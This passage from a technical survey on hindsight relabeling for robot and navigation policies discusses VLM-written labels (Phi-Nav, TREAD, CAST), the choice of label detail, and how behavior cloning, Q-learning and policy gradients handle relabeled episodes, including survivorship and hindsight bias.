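| Contact and force | How hard the gripper pushed the drawer | Contact often, force rarely unless something bends or moves |
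| Order of steps | Whether the stove was on before the pot was in place | Yes, but the last frame may not |
| Side effects | The vase on the floor | Yes, if it is in view |
| Accident or deliberate action | A cup that slipped and happened to land upright on the shelf | Rarely from one episode |
| Prohibitions | "Don't touch the vase" | It can show a touch, but not that anyone had forbidden it |

If a robot drops a cup and it happens to land on a shelf, "put the cup on the shelf" is a true description of the episode, but a policy that copies the robot's movements will usually drop the cup somewhere else. The commanded instruction gives some evidence about whether an outcome was an accident. Several attempts with nearly the same movements but different results would be better evidence.

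Prohibitions have the opposite problem, because too many of them are true of any episode. A robot that has put a cup on a shelf has also not touched the stove, opened the window or lifted the chair. A relabeler could choose among prohibitions by comparing episodes. "Without touching the vase" is worth adding to the 70 careful episodes because the robot did touch the vase in the other 30. A relabeler that is given one episode at a time cannot make this comparison.

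Hu and colleagues list ten kinds of detail for descriptions of robot video, including which arm acted, where the gripper made contact, the path and orientation of the movement, and how the robot recovered from a mistake. The list has no separate entries for force, side effects or prohibitions. Covering the ten kinds still lengthened the average label from 9.3 words to 96.8.

### Phi-Nav: describing the whole route

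Leaving out the route is an obvious problem in navigation, where the instruction often is the route. An agent might have to walk past a mirror, turn left and stop at the kitchen counter. Phi-Nav, the method of Kim, Kim and Lee, relabels the whole path of an agent that explores simulated buildings. Each round of training has three stages:

1. The agent follows a human-written instruction, sometimes taking an expert's action and sometimes its own. At every step it trains to predict the action that the expert would take from there.
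2. A VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, watches video of the path that the agent took and writes a new instruction for it.
3. The agent trains on the same path again, this time copying its own actions under the new instruction.

The VLM's prompt contains one example, a video of an expert's route with the instruction a person wrote for it. The example keeps the new instructions close to the style of the human ones. An efficiency-weighted success score rose from 49.15 to 52.74 with the example, but only to 50.55 without it. The prompt also calls for visible landmarks, natural commands in one flowing paragraph, and a final sentence that tells the agent to stop. It forbids words such as "image" and "camera".

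To limit the effect of false descriptions, Phi-Nav gives each hindsight instruction a weight $\lambda$. The combined training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hindsight}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{hindsight}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, g'),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}}$ penalizes departures from the expert's actions and $g'$ is the new instruction. The weight comes from CLIP. Let $u(v)$ be its vector for a video frame $v$ and $w(x)$ its vector for a piece of text $x$. A coarse score compares the average frame with the whole instruction:

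$$S_{\text{coarse}} = \text{sim}\Bigl(\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} u(v),\; w(g')\Bigr).$$

A finer score uses only the set $M$ of landmark nouns in the instruction, such as "mirror" and "counter". It has two parts:

$$A_{M \to V} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \max_{v \in V}\, \text{sim}(u(v), w(m)), \qquad A_{V \to M} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \max_{m \in M}\, \text{sim}(u(v), w(m)).$$

An invented landmark lowers $A_{M \to V}$, because no frame matches it. A long stretch of the path without any of the named landmarks lowers $A_{V \to M}$. After setting negative values to zero, Phi-Nav takes the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

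$$S_{\text{fine}} = \frac{2\,A_{M \to V}\,A_{V \to M}}{A_{M \to V} + A_{V \to M} + \epsilon}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{S_{\text{coarse}} + S_{\text{fine}}}{2}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. In practice $\lambda$ is mostly between 0.1 and 0.6, with an average of about 0.3.

These formulas check which landmarks appear but not when. They contain only averages and maximums over frames, so playing the video backward gives the same $\lambda$. An instruction to walk from the mirror to the kitchen would score just as well for a walk from the kitchen to the mirror. A low weight doesn't always indicate a bad label. One accurate instruction received only 0.46 because its landmarks looked small on screen, and a path with few distinctive objects received 0.22.

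The main test used R2R-CE, a set of routes averaging about ten meters, with instructions averaging 32 words. An agent succeeds if it stops within three meters of the destination. In buildings absent from training, a navigation system called ETPNav had these success rates:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Without hindsight instructions | 57.21% |
| Phi-Nav | 62.58% |
| Phi-Nav, fixed weight of 0.1 | 59.12% |
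| Phi-Nav, fixed weight of 1.0 | 58.58% |
| Phi-Nav, weight without the landmark check | 61.18% |
| Phi-Nav, labels from a smaller model (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 58.11% |
| Phi-Nav, labels from a newer model (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 60.05% |

The results with fixed weights suggest that trusting every label equally loses much of the benefit. But Kim, Kim and Lee tested no fixed weight near 0.3, the average of the adaptive weight, so part of the adaptive weight's advantage might come from a better average rather than from telling good labels from bad ones. The results for the 3B model are easier to interpret. A weak labeler reduced the gain from about five points to one, even with the weighting.

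On RxR-CE, where the routes are longer and the instructions average about 120 words, success in unseen buildings rose by only 1.04 points, to 55.83%. Kim, Kim and Lee suggest that accurate descriptions are harder to write for long paths. The agent also followed the intended path slightly more closely, with a similarity score of 62.93 compared with 61.90. With an older and weaker agent on R2R-CE, success rose by only one to two points.

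Phi-Nav shows that descriptions of whole routes can be good enough to train on. It is less clear whether describing the route caused the improvement, since no agent in the comparison trained on hindsight labels that gave only the destination. A label like "Go to the kitchen counter" might have provided some of the same benefit, especially since the success rate depends only on where the agent stops.

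### Four kinds of caption for robot arms

For a robot arm there are many more details to choose from than landmarks and turns. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which of them help. They took existing demonstrations with short labels such as "open the drawer", gave a VLM up to ten frames from each clip, and had it write four separate captions. They then trained a policy on each kind of caption, keeping the videos and actions the same.

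The table gives success rates for one kitchen task and an average over several groups of picking and placing tasks, all in simulation:

| Label in training | What it describes | Closing a toaster oven door | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short label | The goal | 60% | 44% |
| Physical motion | How the arm, gripper and objects move | 74% | 46% |
| Scene composition | The room and the visible objects | 52% | 47% |
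| Arm pose | The arm's posture and the state of the gripper | 66% | 44% |
| Reasoning | Why the robot is acting and what should come next | 40% | 48% |

No kind of caption was best on every task. Descriptions of motion raised success at sliding a dishwasher rack from 38% to 75% and at setting a mug under a coffee machine from 29% to 60%. But their average success over 17 kitchen tasks was 46%, only two points above the short labels, and descriptions of arm pose averaged 38%. On some tasks, all four kinds of caption did worse than the short label.

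An "oracle" that used the best label for each task would have averaged 52% on the kitchen tasks. Any real system would probably average less, because the oracle chooses labels after the results are known, which favors labels that scored well by luck.

The team also trained a small model, the instructor, to write a suitable caption from the user's short request and pictures of the scene before the robot starts. For tasks where every caption did worse than the short label, the instructor learned to add nothing. It raised average success on the kitchen tasks from 44% to 49%. Choosing a kind of caption at random gave 46.6%, about half of that gain. Users also don't have to phrase requests like the training labels, because they can ask for a closed oven door and the instructor will add a description of the pushing and pulling.

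This evidence is limited for hindsight relabeling because the clips were demonstrations with known goals, and the VLM received the original task description along with the frames. None of the four prompts specifically covers unwanted side effects, so all four captions could omit a fallen vase. Still, the comparison shows that a detailed label of the wrong kind can do worse than a three-word label, so "more detail" is too vague a recommendation.

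### TREAD: giving each step its own label

Another way to describe how the result was reached is to cut an episode into steps and label each one. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called TREAD. The VLM Gemini 2.5 Pro first writes a plan based on the original instruction and the first frame. If the instruction is to put a mug on a plate, the plan might be to grasp the mug, lift it, move it to the plate and put it down. The model then finds where each step starts and ends in the video. Finally, it rewords the labels, using details such as an object's color or position.

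The pieces keep the order of the steps, and every label stays short. TREAD turned 82 tasks in a simulated benchmark into 146 sub-tasks, using 570 demonstrations. Kuramshin and colleagues then trained two existing policies, Octo and π0-FAST, on a mixture of the pieces and the full demonstrations.

In new combinations of scenes and instructions, π0-FAST's success on single-goal tasks rose from 28% to 34%, with standard errors of 16 to 18 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Octo improved more clearly on tasks with two goals, where the share of attempts in which it completed one goal rose from 13% to 50% after training on the pieces without the rewording. But Octo never completed both goals, and π0-FAST's rate of completing both fell from 7% to zero. Averaged over all the tests, success rose from 49% to 53% for π0-FAST and from 41% to 47% for Octo, with standard errors of about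 10 points.

Kuramshin and colleagues suspect that short labels for single steps are a poor match for long instructions, which would explain why rewording helped less on tasks with two goals. Describing each step separately also leaves out how the steps fit together. For example, the label "move the mug" omits that the policy still has to place the pudding.

Using TREAD on failures would need care because its plan comes from the original instruction, and the second prompt asks the VLM to find the planned steps in the video. If the robot never grasped the mug, the plan would contain a false label before the VLM had seen the video. Mistakes can occur even with successful demonstrations. In a worked example in TREAD's prompt, the task is to put a mug on the left plate, but the steps move it to the right plate, perhaps because left and right depend on the viewpoint.

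### Rating an episode instead of describing it

Ai and colleagues argue that longer captions aren't enough, because some important details are subtle or hard to put into words, such as what a neatly folded T-shirt looks like. Their policy, π0.7, trains on failures as well as good demonstrations. Along with language, its prompt can include the episode's length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a marker for whether the robot made a mistake in a given part of the episode. People assign the scores and mark the mistakes. When the robot is in use, the prompt can specify high speed, high quality and no mistakes.

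In the vase example, all 100 episodes could keep the label "put the cup on the shelf", and the 30 careless ones would also have a low score and a mistake marker. The user's sentence stays short, and the request for careful work becomes a standard setting. Ai and colleagues report that this kind of detailed context let them add mixed-quality data without hurting performance.

A single score doesn't show what went wrong, though. A slow episode and one in which a vase broke might both get a 2, so a user who minds breakage but not slowness couldn't ask the robot to avoid only breakage. The scores also depend on someone noticing the fault. A person who watches the robot press on the drawer may give it a low score for getting stuck without learning how much force it used.

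### Do robots obey instructions about manner?

Labels that describe the means help only if the policy responds to that wording. *InstructMove* (2026) cites evidence that strong policies can act on habits triggered by the scene instead of following the instruction. If a policy always does the same thing when it sees a bowl, adding "slowly" or "from the left" may have no effect. Kim, Wang and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in a policy trained on short labels. While it closed the toaster oven door, almost all of its attention to the prompt was on a marker at the beginning and hardly any was on the instruction. The policy trained on descriptions of motion spread its attention over words such as "oven door" and "push". This is one illustrative example, and attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses.

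Tests on real robots give more direct evidence. Hu and colleagues trained two-armed robots on either ordinary instructions or an equal mixture of ordinary and detailed ones. The mixture raised the average score from 49.9 to 62.7 out of 100. Compliance improved by 23 points for instructions about pose and by 18 points for instructions about the direction of approach. The ordinary labels usually mentioned neither. In the same scene, different detailed instructions led to visibly different movements.

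*TempoBridge* (2026) tested whether a robot arm could perform one half of a task "quickly" and the other half "slowly", for example when picking up a mug and placing it on a coaster. With TempoBridge, the median speed was higher in the "quickly" parts for all three tasks, although the policy had no demonstrations labeled by speed. The analysis included only successful attempts, 60 with TempoBridge and 60 with the unmodified policy, so it doesn't show whether hurrying made the robot fail more often.

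Side effects need a different test. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark with cluttered scenes, reports collisions with objects and furniture separately from task success. An episode in which the robot completes the task but knocks over a vase would therefore count toward both rates. But counting collisions doesn't show whether a policy would obey "don't touch the vase". Testing that would require pairs of attempts in the same scene, one with the prohibition and one without.

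*Faster and Better?* (2026), an audit of robot benchmarks, recommends that benchmarks state necessary constraints explicitly and remove checks for unstated requirements. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where everyone should know the rules. But someone at home who asks for a cup on the shelf will leave nearly every constraint unstated, and a robot that learned only from explicit constraints would still have to guess about the vase.

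### The case for short labels

The more details a label includes, the more likely it is to contain an error. If a relabeler gets each detail right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a label with five details is entirely correct 77% of the time. With 23 details, the average number of facts per video in the benchmark of Hu and colleagues, that falls to 31%. An agent can still learn from the correct details in a label that has one wrong, as HIGhER's noise test showed, but current models are weakest at describing movement, which matters most in a label describing how the result was reached.

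More detailed descriptions also leave fewer episodes that match each one. Five yes-or-no details can combine in 32 ways, so 100 episodes would average about three per combination. Because descriptions share words, a policy can apply what it learned about "around the vase" to other combinations, but it still needs enough examples to learn the phrase.

A user who wants a cup put on the shelf probably doesn't care which way the robot's elbow points. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model to choose commands for a robot. According to the model's prompt, overly specific commands can be unlike anything in the policy's training and fail, while vague commands such as "move to the right and grasp" can send the robot to the wrong object. Either kind of label can therefore be a poor match for the policy.

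Short labels also leave the policy free to find a better route than the one in the failed attempt. This helps when the recorded movement was clumsy and a later reward or rating favors a cleaner one. It helps much less in pure behavior cloning, where the policy is trained only to copy the recorded routes.

Hu and colleagues got their best results by training on both kinds of label. In simulation, success peaked when the ratio of detailed to ordinary labels was between 1:2 and 1:1. On their largest dataset, the best mixture reached 86.8% success on the easier version of the tasks, compared with 71.8% for ordinary labels alone. The language may not explain the whole difference, because the mixture also gave more weight to 5,872 episodes that the team had selected as representative. Only those episodes had detailed labels, while the ordinary labels covered all 86,662.

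A sensible default for hindsight relabeling is a short label that states the result, with a few words about the means when attempts differed in a way users would care about. People checked the detailed labels in Hu and colleagues' training data, but a relabeler that works during training usually has nobody to correct it. It has a fair chance of detecting that a vase standing in the first frame is lying on the floor in the last, but without a force sensor it is unlikely to detect that the gripper pressed on a drawer with 100 newtons of force.

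## Training on relabeled episodes

Behavior cloning, Q-learning and policy gradients can all use relabeled episodes. Behavior cloning needs only a true label. Q-learning also needs rewards under the new instruction, and policy gradients need both of these plus the probability of each action under the original and new instructions.

### Behavior cloning

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the loss for behavior cloning as the negative log-probability of the recorded actions. With the hindsight instruction $g'$ in place of the commanded one, it becomes

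$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, g')\right],$$

where the average runs over all steps of the relabeled episodes. In the blue cube example, lowering this loss makes the three movements more probable under "reach the blue cube".

The formula contains no reward, so nobody has to score the individual steps. But cloning also can't use an episode as a bad example. The original record pairs the instruction "reach the green cube" with the arm reaching for the blue one, so it has to stay out of the training data. Otherwise, the policy will learn to reach for the blue cube when someone asks for the green one.

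### Off-policy Q-learning

A Q-network estimates $Q(s, a, g)$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and pursues the goal $g$ from then on. Each later step counts for less by a factor $\gamma$, which is slightly below 1. For a relabeled step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the algorithm recomputes the reward under $g'$ and forms a target, as *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes:

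$$y_t = r(s_{t+1}, g') + \gamma\, Q\bigl(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}, g'), g'\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_Q = \bigl(Q(s_t, a_t, g') - y_t\bigr)^2.$$

If the step ends the episode, the target is just the reward. Touching the blue cube therefore gives the third step a value of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second step then gets 0.9 and the first 0.81, so the reward at the end spreads back to the earlier movements.

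An update with a one-step target needs no correction for the change of instruction. The action $a_t$ is an input to the Q-network, so it doesn't matter why the agent chose it, and the next action in the target comes from the current policy under $g'$, not from the recording. A target that adds up the rewards of several recorded steps does need a correction, because it depends on actions that the agent chose under the old instruction.

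### Policy gradients

A policy gradient method runs the policy, then makes actions more probable if high rewards followed them. This requires a fair sample of what the policy does under a given instruction. Relabeled episodes are not a fair sample, because the policy would usually have acted differently if it had received $g'$ at the start. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* gives this as the reason relabeled episodes are off-policy.

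Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight policy gradients*, derive a correction. The probability of an episode under the instruction $g$ is

$$p(\tau \mid g) = p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

We want the expected reward under $g'$, but the episodes come from $g$. Multiplying and dividing by $p(\tau \mid g)$ gives

$$\sum_\tau p(\tau \mid g')\, R(\tau, g') = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid g)\, \frac{p(\tau \mid g')}{p(\tau \mid g)}\, R(\tau, g').$$

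The starting state and the physics are the same under both instructions, so they cancel, and only the policy's own choices remain:

$$\frac{p(\tau \mid g')}{p(\tau \mid g)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g')}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)}.$$

Suppose a robot reaches the blue cube in 10% of episodes when told to reach the green one, and in 60% when told to reach the blue one. If reaching a cube takes a single decision, the ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6. Of 100 episodes under the green instruction, 10 end at the blue cube. Counting each six times gives 60, the number expected in 100 episodes under the blue instruction.

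Rauber and colleagues also prove that each reward has to be weighted only by the ratios of the actions that came before it. This shortens the product for early rewards, but it hardly helps when the only reward comes at the end.

Over many steps, the product becomes useless. If each ratio is 0.9, the product over 100 steps is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is about 14,000. Shrinking is the typical case. For actions chosen under $g$, the average ratio is exactly 1, but the average of its logarithm is

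$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, g)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g')}{\pi(a \mid s, g)}\right] = -\,\text{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s, g)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s, g')\bigr) \le 0,$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. Most products therefore fall toward zero as episodes get longer, while a few huge ones keep the average at 1. With a realistic number of episodes, the gradient depends almost entirely on whether one of those few is in the batch.

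Xu and colleagues measured this on a robot policy. The median product was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$, and 16.6% of the products were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The largest 10% made up 68.7% of the total weight. Training with the full product worked worse than training without relabeling, so their method corrects only for the current step.

Rauber and colleagues had seen unstable learning in much shorter episodes, so they divided each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. This introduces some bias but makes the estimate steadier. In a simulated task where an arm has at most 50 steps to push a block to a target, this raised the average score from 4.4 without hindsight to 13.2. However, when Xu and colleagues tried a similar rescaling on their robot policy, it also did worse than training without relabeling.

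It is hard to say which of the three methods is best in general. Rauber and colleagues compared their method with a Q-network that used hindsight replay. The Q-network was far better in a maze of four rooms and in the game Ms. Pac-Man, but learned nothing on the block-pushing task. They conclude that choosing a method requires experimentation.

Xu and colleagues tested cloning by adapting an earlier method that imitates relabeled episodes. After 20 training steps on one set of simulated tasks, its success rate was 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for reinforcement learning without relabeling and 29.1% for reinforcement learning with their form of relabeling. The earlier method was designed for language models, so a version designed for robots might do better.

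### When a lucky result gets a true label

Suppose a robot throws a ball at a bin 100 times and 10 of the throws land. It also carries the ball to the bin and places it inside 10 times, and all 10 placements succeed. The relabeler gives these 20 episodes the label "put the ball in the bin", which is true of every one of them. A policy that clones the 20 episodes will throw half the time and succeed

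$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 55\%$$

of the time, although the data contain a method that never fails.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove a general version of this. With unlimited data and a perfect network, cloning relabeled episodes produces the policy

$$\pi(a \mid s, g') \propto P(g' \mid s, a)\,\beta(a \mid s),$$

where $P(g' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads to the outcome $g'$, and $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the robot took that action under all instructions combined. Throwing is ten times less reliable than placing, but the robot did it ten times as often, so the two come out equal.

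The 55% success rate is still better than the 18% in the original 110 attempts. If the robot practices only this instruction and clones its successes again, the next policy throws about 9% of the time and the one after that 1%. Eysenbach and colleagues show that repeated cloning reaches the best policy when the robot practices a single task and the updates are exact.

With several tasks, cloning can make a good policy worse. For example, a robot may have learned to place the ball in the bin whenever it is asked to. The next batch contains 100 of these episodes and 900 in which the robot was asked to throw the ball at the wall above the bin. If 10% of those throws fall into the bin, the label "put the ball in the bin" now covers 100 placements and 90 throws. Cloning them lowers the success rate from 100% to about 57%.

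Eysenbach and colleagues found the same effect in small experiments. In a navigation task with two goals, the agent received one goal nine times as often as the other. An agent trained by cloning learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because it kept copying movements toward the common goal. Their proof assumes unlimited data, so more episodes or a bigger network won't solve the problem.

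Their remedy is to train a second policy, $\pi_N(a \mid s)$, that copies all the actions without seeing any instruction. The robot then chooses actions in proportion to

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s, g')}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\,\beta(a \mid s, g'),$$

where $\beta(a \mid s, g')$ is the old policy for that instruction. In the example with the wall, throws make up 47% of the episodes labeled "put the ball in the bin" but 90% of all episodes, a ratio of 0.53. For placements, the ratio is 53% to 10%, or 5.3. The second is ten times the first, which matches the true difference in reliability. The old policy never threw when someone asked for the ball in the bin, so the new one doesn't either.

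On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the remedy produced a median improvement of only 3%. It rose to 149% when the team made some actions much more common than others, and to 62% when they did the same with goals. These tasks didn't use language, but a robot that keeps failing in the same way will also produce lopsided data.

Lucky outcomes can distort a Q-network's value estimates even more. The 90 throws that miss get a label such as "throw the ball on the floor", so every throw labeled "put the ball in the bin" succeeds. A network trained only on the relabeled copies would assign throwing as high a value as placing. If throwing takes fewer steps, its value would be higher, and the robot would throw and succeed 10% of the time.

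Keeping the original records helps only for throws the robot made when its goal was to put the ball in the bin. *USHER* (Schramm, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes a common setting in which hindsight replay uses the original goal for one in five samples and a reached goal for the other four. If we treat a throw as one action, 100 throws at the bin give 100 samples with the original goal, 10 of them successes, and 40 relabeled samples with the bin as the goal, all of which count as successes. The estimated success rate is 50/140, or 36%, instead of 10%.

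Schramm and colleagues call this survivorship bias, and say it makes agents tend to "run red lights". In their smallest example, a robot can take a long safe path or a short one through an area that has a 75% chance of stopping it. With hindsight replay the robot learns to take the short path, while with ordinary Q-learning it learns to take the long one. In another environment, one action moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Relabeling makes that place the new goal, so the action seems to reach any goal reliably, and the agent learns to take it every time.

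USHER corrects the bias by adding goals chosen independently of the outcome and by weighting each sample according to how much the outcome changed the chance of its label. The label "put the ball in the bin" has a 10% chance before the throw lands and is certain after a successful one, so a successful throw should count about a tenth as much. Schramm and colleagues report that this removed the bias in several simulated environments without slowing learning. However, they got the best results by limiting the weights to between roughly 0.77 and 1.3, which would leave most of the bias in place for a single action as risky as this throw. Estimating each label's chance in advance would also be harder for free-form sentences than for positions.

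A simpler safeguard is to label the misses with the same sentence. If the 90 throws that missed are also labeled "put the ball in the bin", with a reward of 0, the estimate for throwing is correct. The negative advice in ACTRCE works similarly.

The sources disagree about whether policy-gradient methods are biased. Rauber and colleagues prove that their basic correction is unbiased, but *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists their method among those with a bias like that of hindsight replay. The versions that Rauber and colleagues tested are approximations, because they rescale the weights and use only some of the goals.

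Luck matters only if the same action can lead to different results. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* proves that hindsight replay has no bias in deterministic environments, and describes typical robotic environments as deterministic. That is reasonable for simulators, but a real gripper sometimes slips. A policy that relies on a camera also can't distinguish a full bottle from an empty one if they look alike, so the same action can have different results even when the camera image is the same.

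### Crediting a misstep as intended

A robot told to reach the green cube might touch the blue one because it confused the two colors, or because it bumped into the blue cube on its way to the green one. The label "reach the blue cube" is true of what happened in both cases. It also matches what the robot was trying to reach if the robot confused the colors, but if the robot bumped into the blue cube by accident, the label turns a clumsy approach to the green cube into an example of how to reach the blue one.

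Röder and colleagues use this idea, known as hindsight bias, to explain why HEIR did worse than HIPSS in their hardest setting. They suggest that HIPSS's more varied labels were less likely to tie a misstep firmly to one instruction, but they did not test this. The paper doesn't report how often the arm misinterpreted an instruction and how often it merely moved badly.

There are also reasons to doubt the explanation. The learning algorithm is off-policy and estimates Q-values, so in principle it can learn from an action whatever goal the robot was pursuing. The simulator is deterministic, so the same movements from the same position would touch the blue cube again.

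The probability ratio is low if the policy would hardly ever have made these movements when told to reach the blue cube. One could check whether relabeled episodes with low ratios do the most harm. Eysenbach and colleagues designed a filter that discards episodes whose ratio is far from 1, but found that their method worked without it.

### Wasted motion

An agent told to cool a cup might walk to the microwave, go back and forth between two cabinets, and eventually put a mug on the fridge. "Put a mug on the fridge" is a true label, but most of the episode is irrelevant to it. Behavior cloning trains the agent to copy the detours too. Q-learning partly discourages them, because with $\gamma = 0.98$ a ten-step detour lowers the value of the action that starts it by about 18%.

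*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Hindsight Supervised Learning. A large language model reads each episode and lists every goal the agent achieved, including any it achieved on the way to a success. For each goal, the method keeps the episode up to the step where the agent achieved it. It then uses two techniques to limit the effect of actions that didn't help the agent reach the goal.

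One is to ignore irrelevant actions. The language model marks each action as relevant ($z_t = 1$) or irrelevant ($z_t = 0$) to the new goal, and the loss counts only the relevant ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \tau_{t-1}, o_t, g').$$

The irrelevant actions remain in the history $\tau_{t-1}$ that the policy receives as input, but the policy doesn't learn to repeat them. Searching for an object can count as relevant, since the agent may have to look around before it can do anything else.

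The other technique is to train more often on episodes that are both difficult and efficient. An episode with $n$ relevant actions out of $T$ gets the weight

$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.8} n.$$

An episode with 8 relevant actions out of 10 has a weight of about 6.7. The same 8 actions spread over 30 steps have a weight of 2.8, and a perfect episode of 3 steps has a weight of 3. Without the final factor $n$, easy tasks that an agent often completes by accident would dominate training.

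Li and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent types commands such as "go to fridge 1" and reads what happens. The agent was a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the relabeler was the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Relabeled episodes made up 30% of the training objective, and expert demonstrations made up the rest. The table gives success rates in familiar and new rooms:

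| Training | 800 demonstrations: familiar / new | Over 3,200 demonstrations: familiar / new |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.9% / 55.2% | 82.1% / 78.4% |
| With Hindsight Supervised Learning | 85.0% / 83.6% | 93.6% / 97.8% |
| The same, but copying irrelevant actions | 62.9% / 58.2% | 87.1% / 90.3% |
| The same, but with equal weights | 82.1% / 80.0% | 93.6% / 93.3% |
| Relabeling only the final goal of failures | 79.3% / 67.9% | 75.7% / 70.2% |

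With 800 demonstrations, relabeling barely helped unless the loss ignored the irrelevant actions. Li and colleagues suggest that a weakly trained agent goes back and forth a lot, so its episodes contain more irrelevant actions. The weights had a smaller effect, mainly in new rooms.

The variant in the last row is closest to ordinary hindsight relabeling, and with all the demonstrations it did worse than no relabeling. Li and colleagues point out that a better agent produces fewer failed episodes to relabel. That would explain a smaller benefit, but not a success rate below that of demonstrations alone. The paper doesn't report how much these variants' results differ between training runs. The full method averaged 93.6% and 96.3% over three runs, compared with 79.5% and 75.9% for demonstrations only.

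The relabeler was fairly reliable, with correct labels for 180 of 200 relabeled episodes checked by hand. One of the wrong labels was "put a cool tomato in fridge", for an agent that had cooled a tomato but never put it in the fridge. When the same large model acted as the agent, it completed only 34% of the tasks in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones. This supports the idea that describing what an agent did is easier than carrying out a task.

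It is unclear how well this would work for a robot arm. In ALFWorld, one action is a complete step such as picking up a mug, and the text describes its effect. A robot arm makes many small movements per second, so a relabeler would have to mark stretches of video instead. Li and colleagues also note that an action can be relevant but inefficient, which a yes-or-no mark can't express. If an arm took a roundabout path to the right mug, the relabeler would mark every movement as relevant.

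### When the policy can ignore the instruction

If every recording of a chest of drawers has the label "open the drawer", a policy can predict the movements from the image alone, so training doesn't require it to use the label. This happens even if the label is true and the movements are efficient.

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, describe the problem in terms of information. The instruction $\ell$ is useful to the extent that it helps predict the action $a$ once the policy has the observation $o$:

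$$I(a; \ell \mid o) = H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid \ell, o).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the robot always drives straight at a certain junction, $H(a \mid o) = 0$ and the instruction adds no information about the action. If the robot turns left, turns right and drives straight equally often, and the instruction determines which, it adds about 1.6 bits.

Relabeled failures can provide some of this variety, because different attempts in the same scene may end differently. But if a robot grabs the tape every time, relabeling gives one instruction per scene again. CAST creates the missing variety by adding counterfactual instructions and matching actions for things the robot could have done but didn't.

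The navigation version starts with recordings of robots driving around indoors and outdoors, which had no language labels:

1. The VLM Gemini 2.5 Pro describes the scenes in each recording and writes several hindsight instructions. It then receives a list of the robot's turns and removes instructions that contradict them. The first pass produced 320,000 labels for 65,000 episodes, and filtering left 65,000 labels for 16,000 episodes.
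2. A program cuts the recordings into simple pieces such as "turn left" and "go forward". A small policy learns to carry out these basic commands.
3. At the points between pieces, the VLM proposes other instructions that would have been possible, each with a basic command. Where the robot turned right into a hallway, the alternative might be to go left to a door.
4. The small policy generates eight steps of movement for each alternative. This added 86,000 short action sequences, each starting from a real camera image.

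The final policy, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, trains on both the hindsight instructions and the alternatives. The same image appears with several instructions that call for different movements, so the policy can't predict the right movement without the instruction.

Many of the labels were wrong. Eleven people judged 440 of them and found about 60% of the hindsight instructions and 70% of the counterfactual ones correct. The VLM usually recognized the objects but often misdescribed how the robot moved in relation to them. Some of the invented movements would probably have caused a collision.

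Glossop and colleagues tested the policy on a real robot with 27 instructions, five times each. They compared it with an otherwise identical policy that had trained only on the hindsight instructions. Adding up the paper's results for the individual instructions gives these totals:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Hindsight only | With CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | "Move to the orange chair" | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
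| Keep following something | "Move along the white wall" | 2 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Move relative to something | "Move to the left of the chair" | 14 of 45 | 17 of 45 |
| All | | 23 of 135 (17%) | 68 of 135 (50%) |

The paper reports a 27% improvement, but these counts give a difference of 33 percentage points, and either is large. According to Glossop and colleagues, the policy trained only on hindsight instructions mostly drove around sensibly without following its instructions.

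One result doesn't fit this explanation. The hindsight-only policy passed a pillar on the instructed side in all ten attempts, five on the left and five on the right, which a policy that ignored the instruction could not have done. The policy with CAST succeeded in only one of five attempts on each side.

The team also tried CAST on a robot arm, using recordings that already had labels. When the target was the only object to choose, CAST succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts and the standard policy in 32. With other objects on the table, the standard policy fell to 19 successes, while the paper reports 35 for CAST, although its results for the six tasks add up to 32. A test with a single object can therefore fail to show that a policy isn't using the instruction.

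CAST's policy learned from more varied movements as well as more varied sentences, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the language. The movements CAST invented are also less trustworthy than those in relabeled episodes, because no robot had carried them out.

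## A full run: relabeling a robot's failures during reinforcement learning

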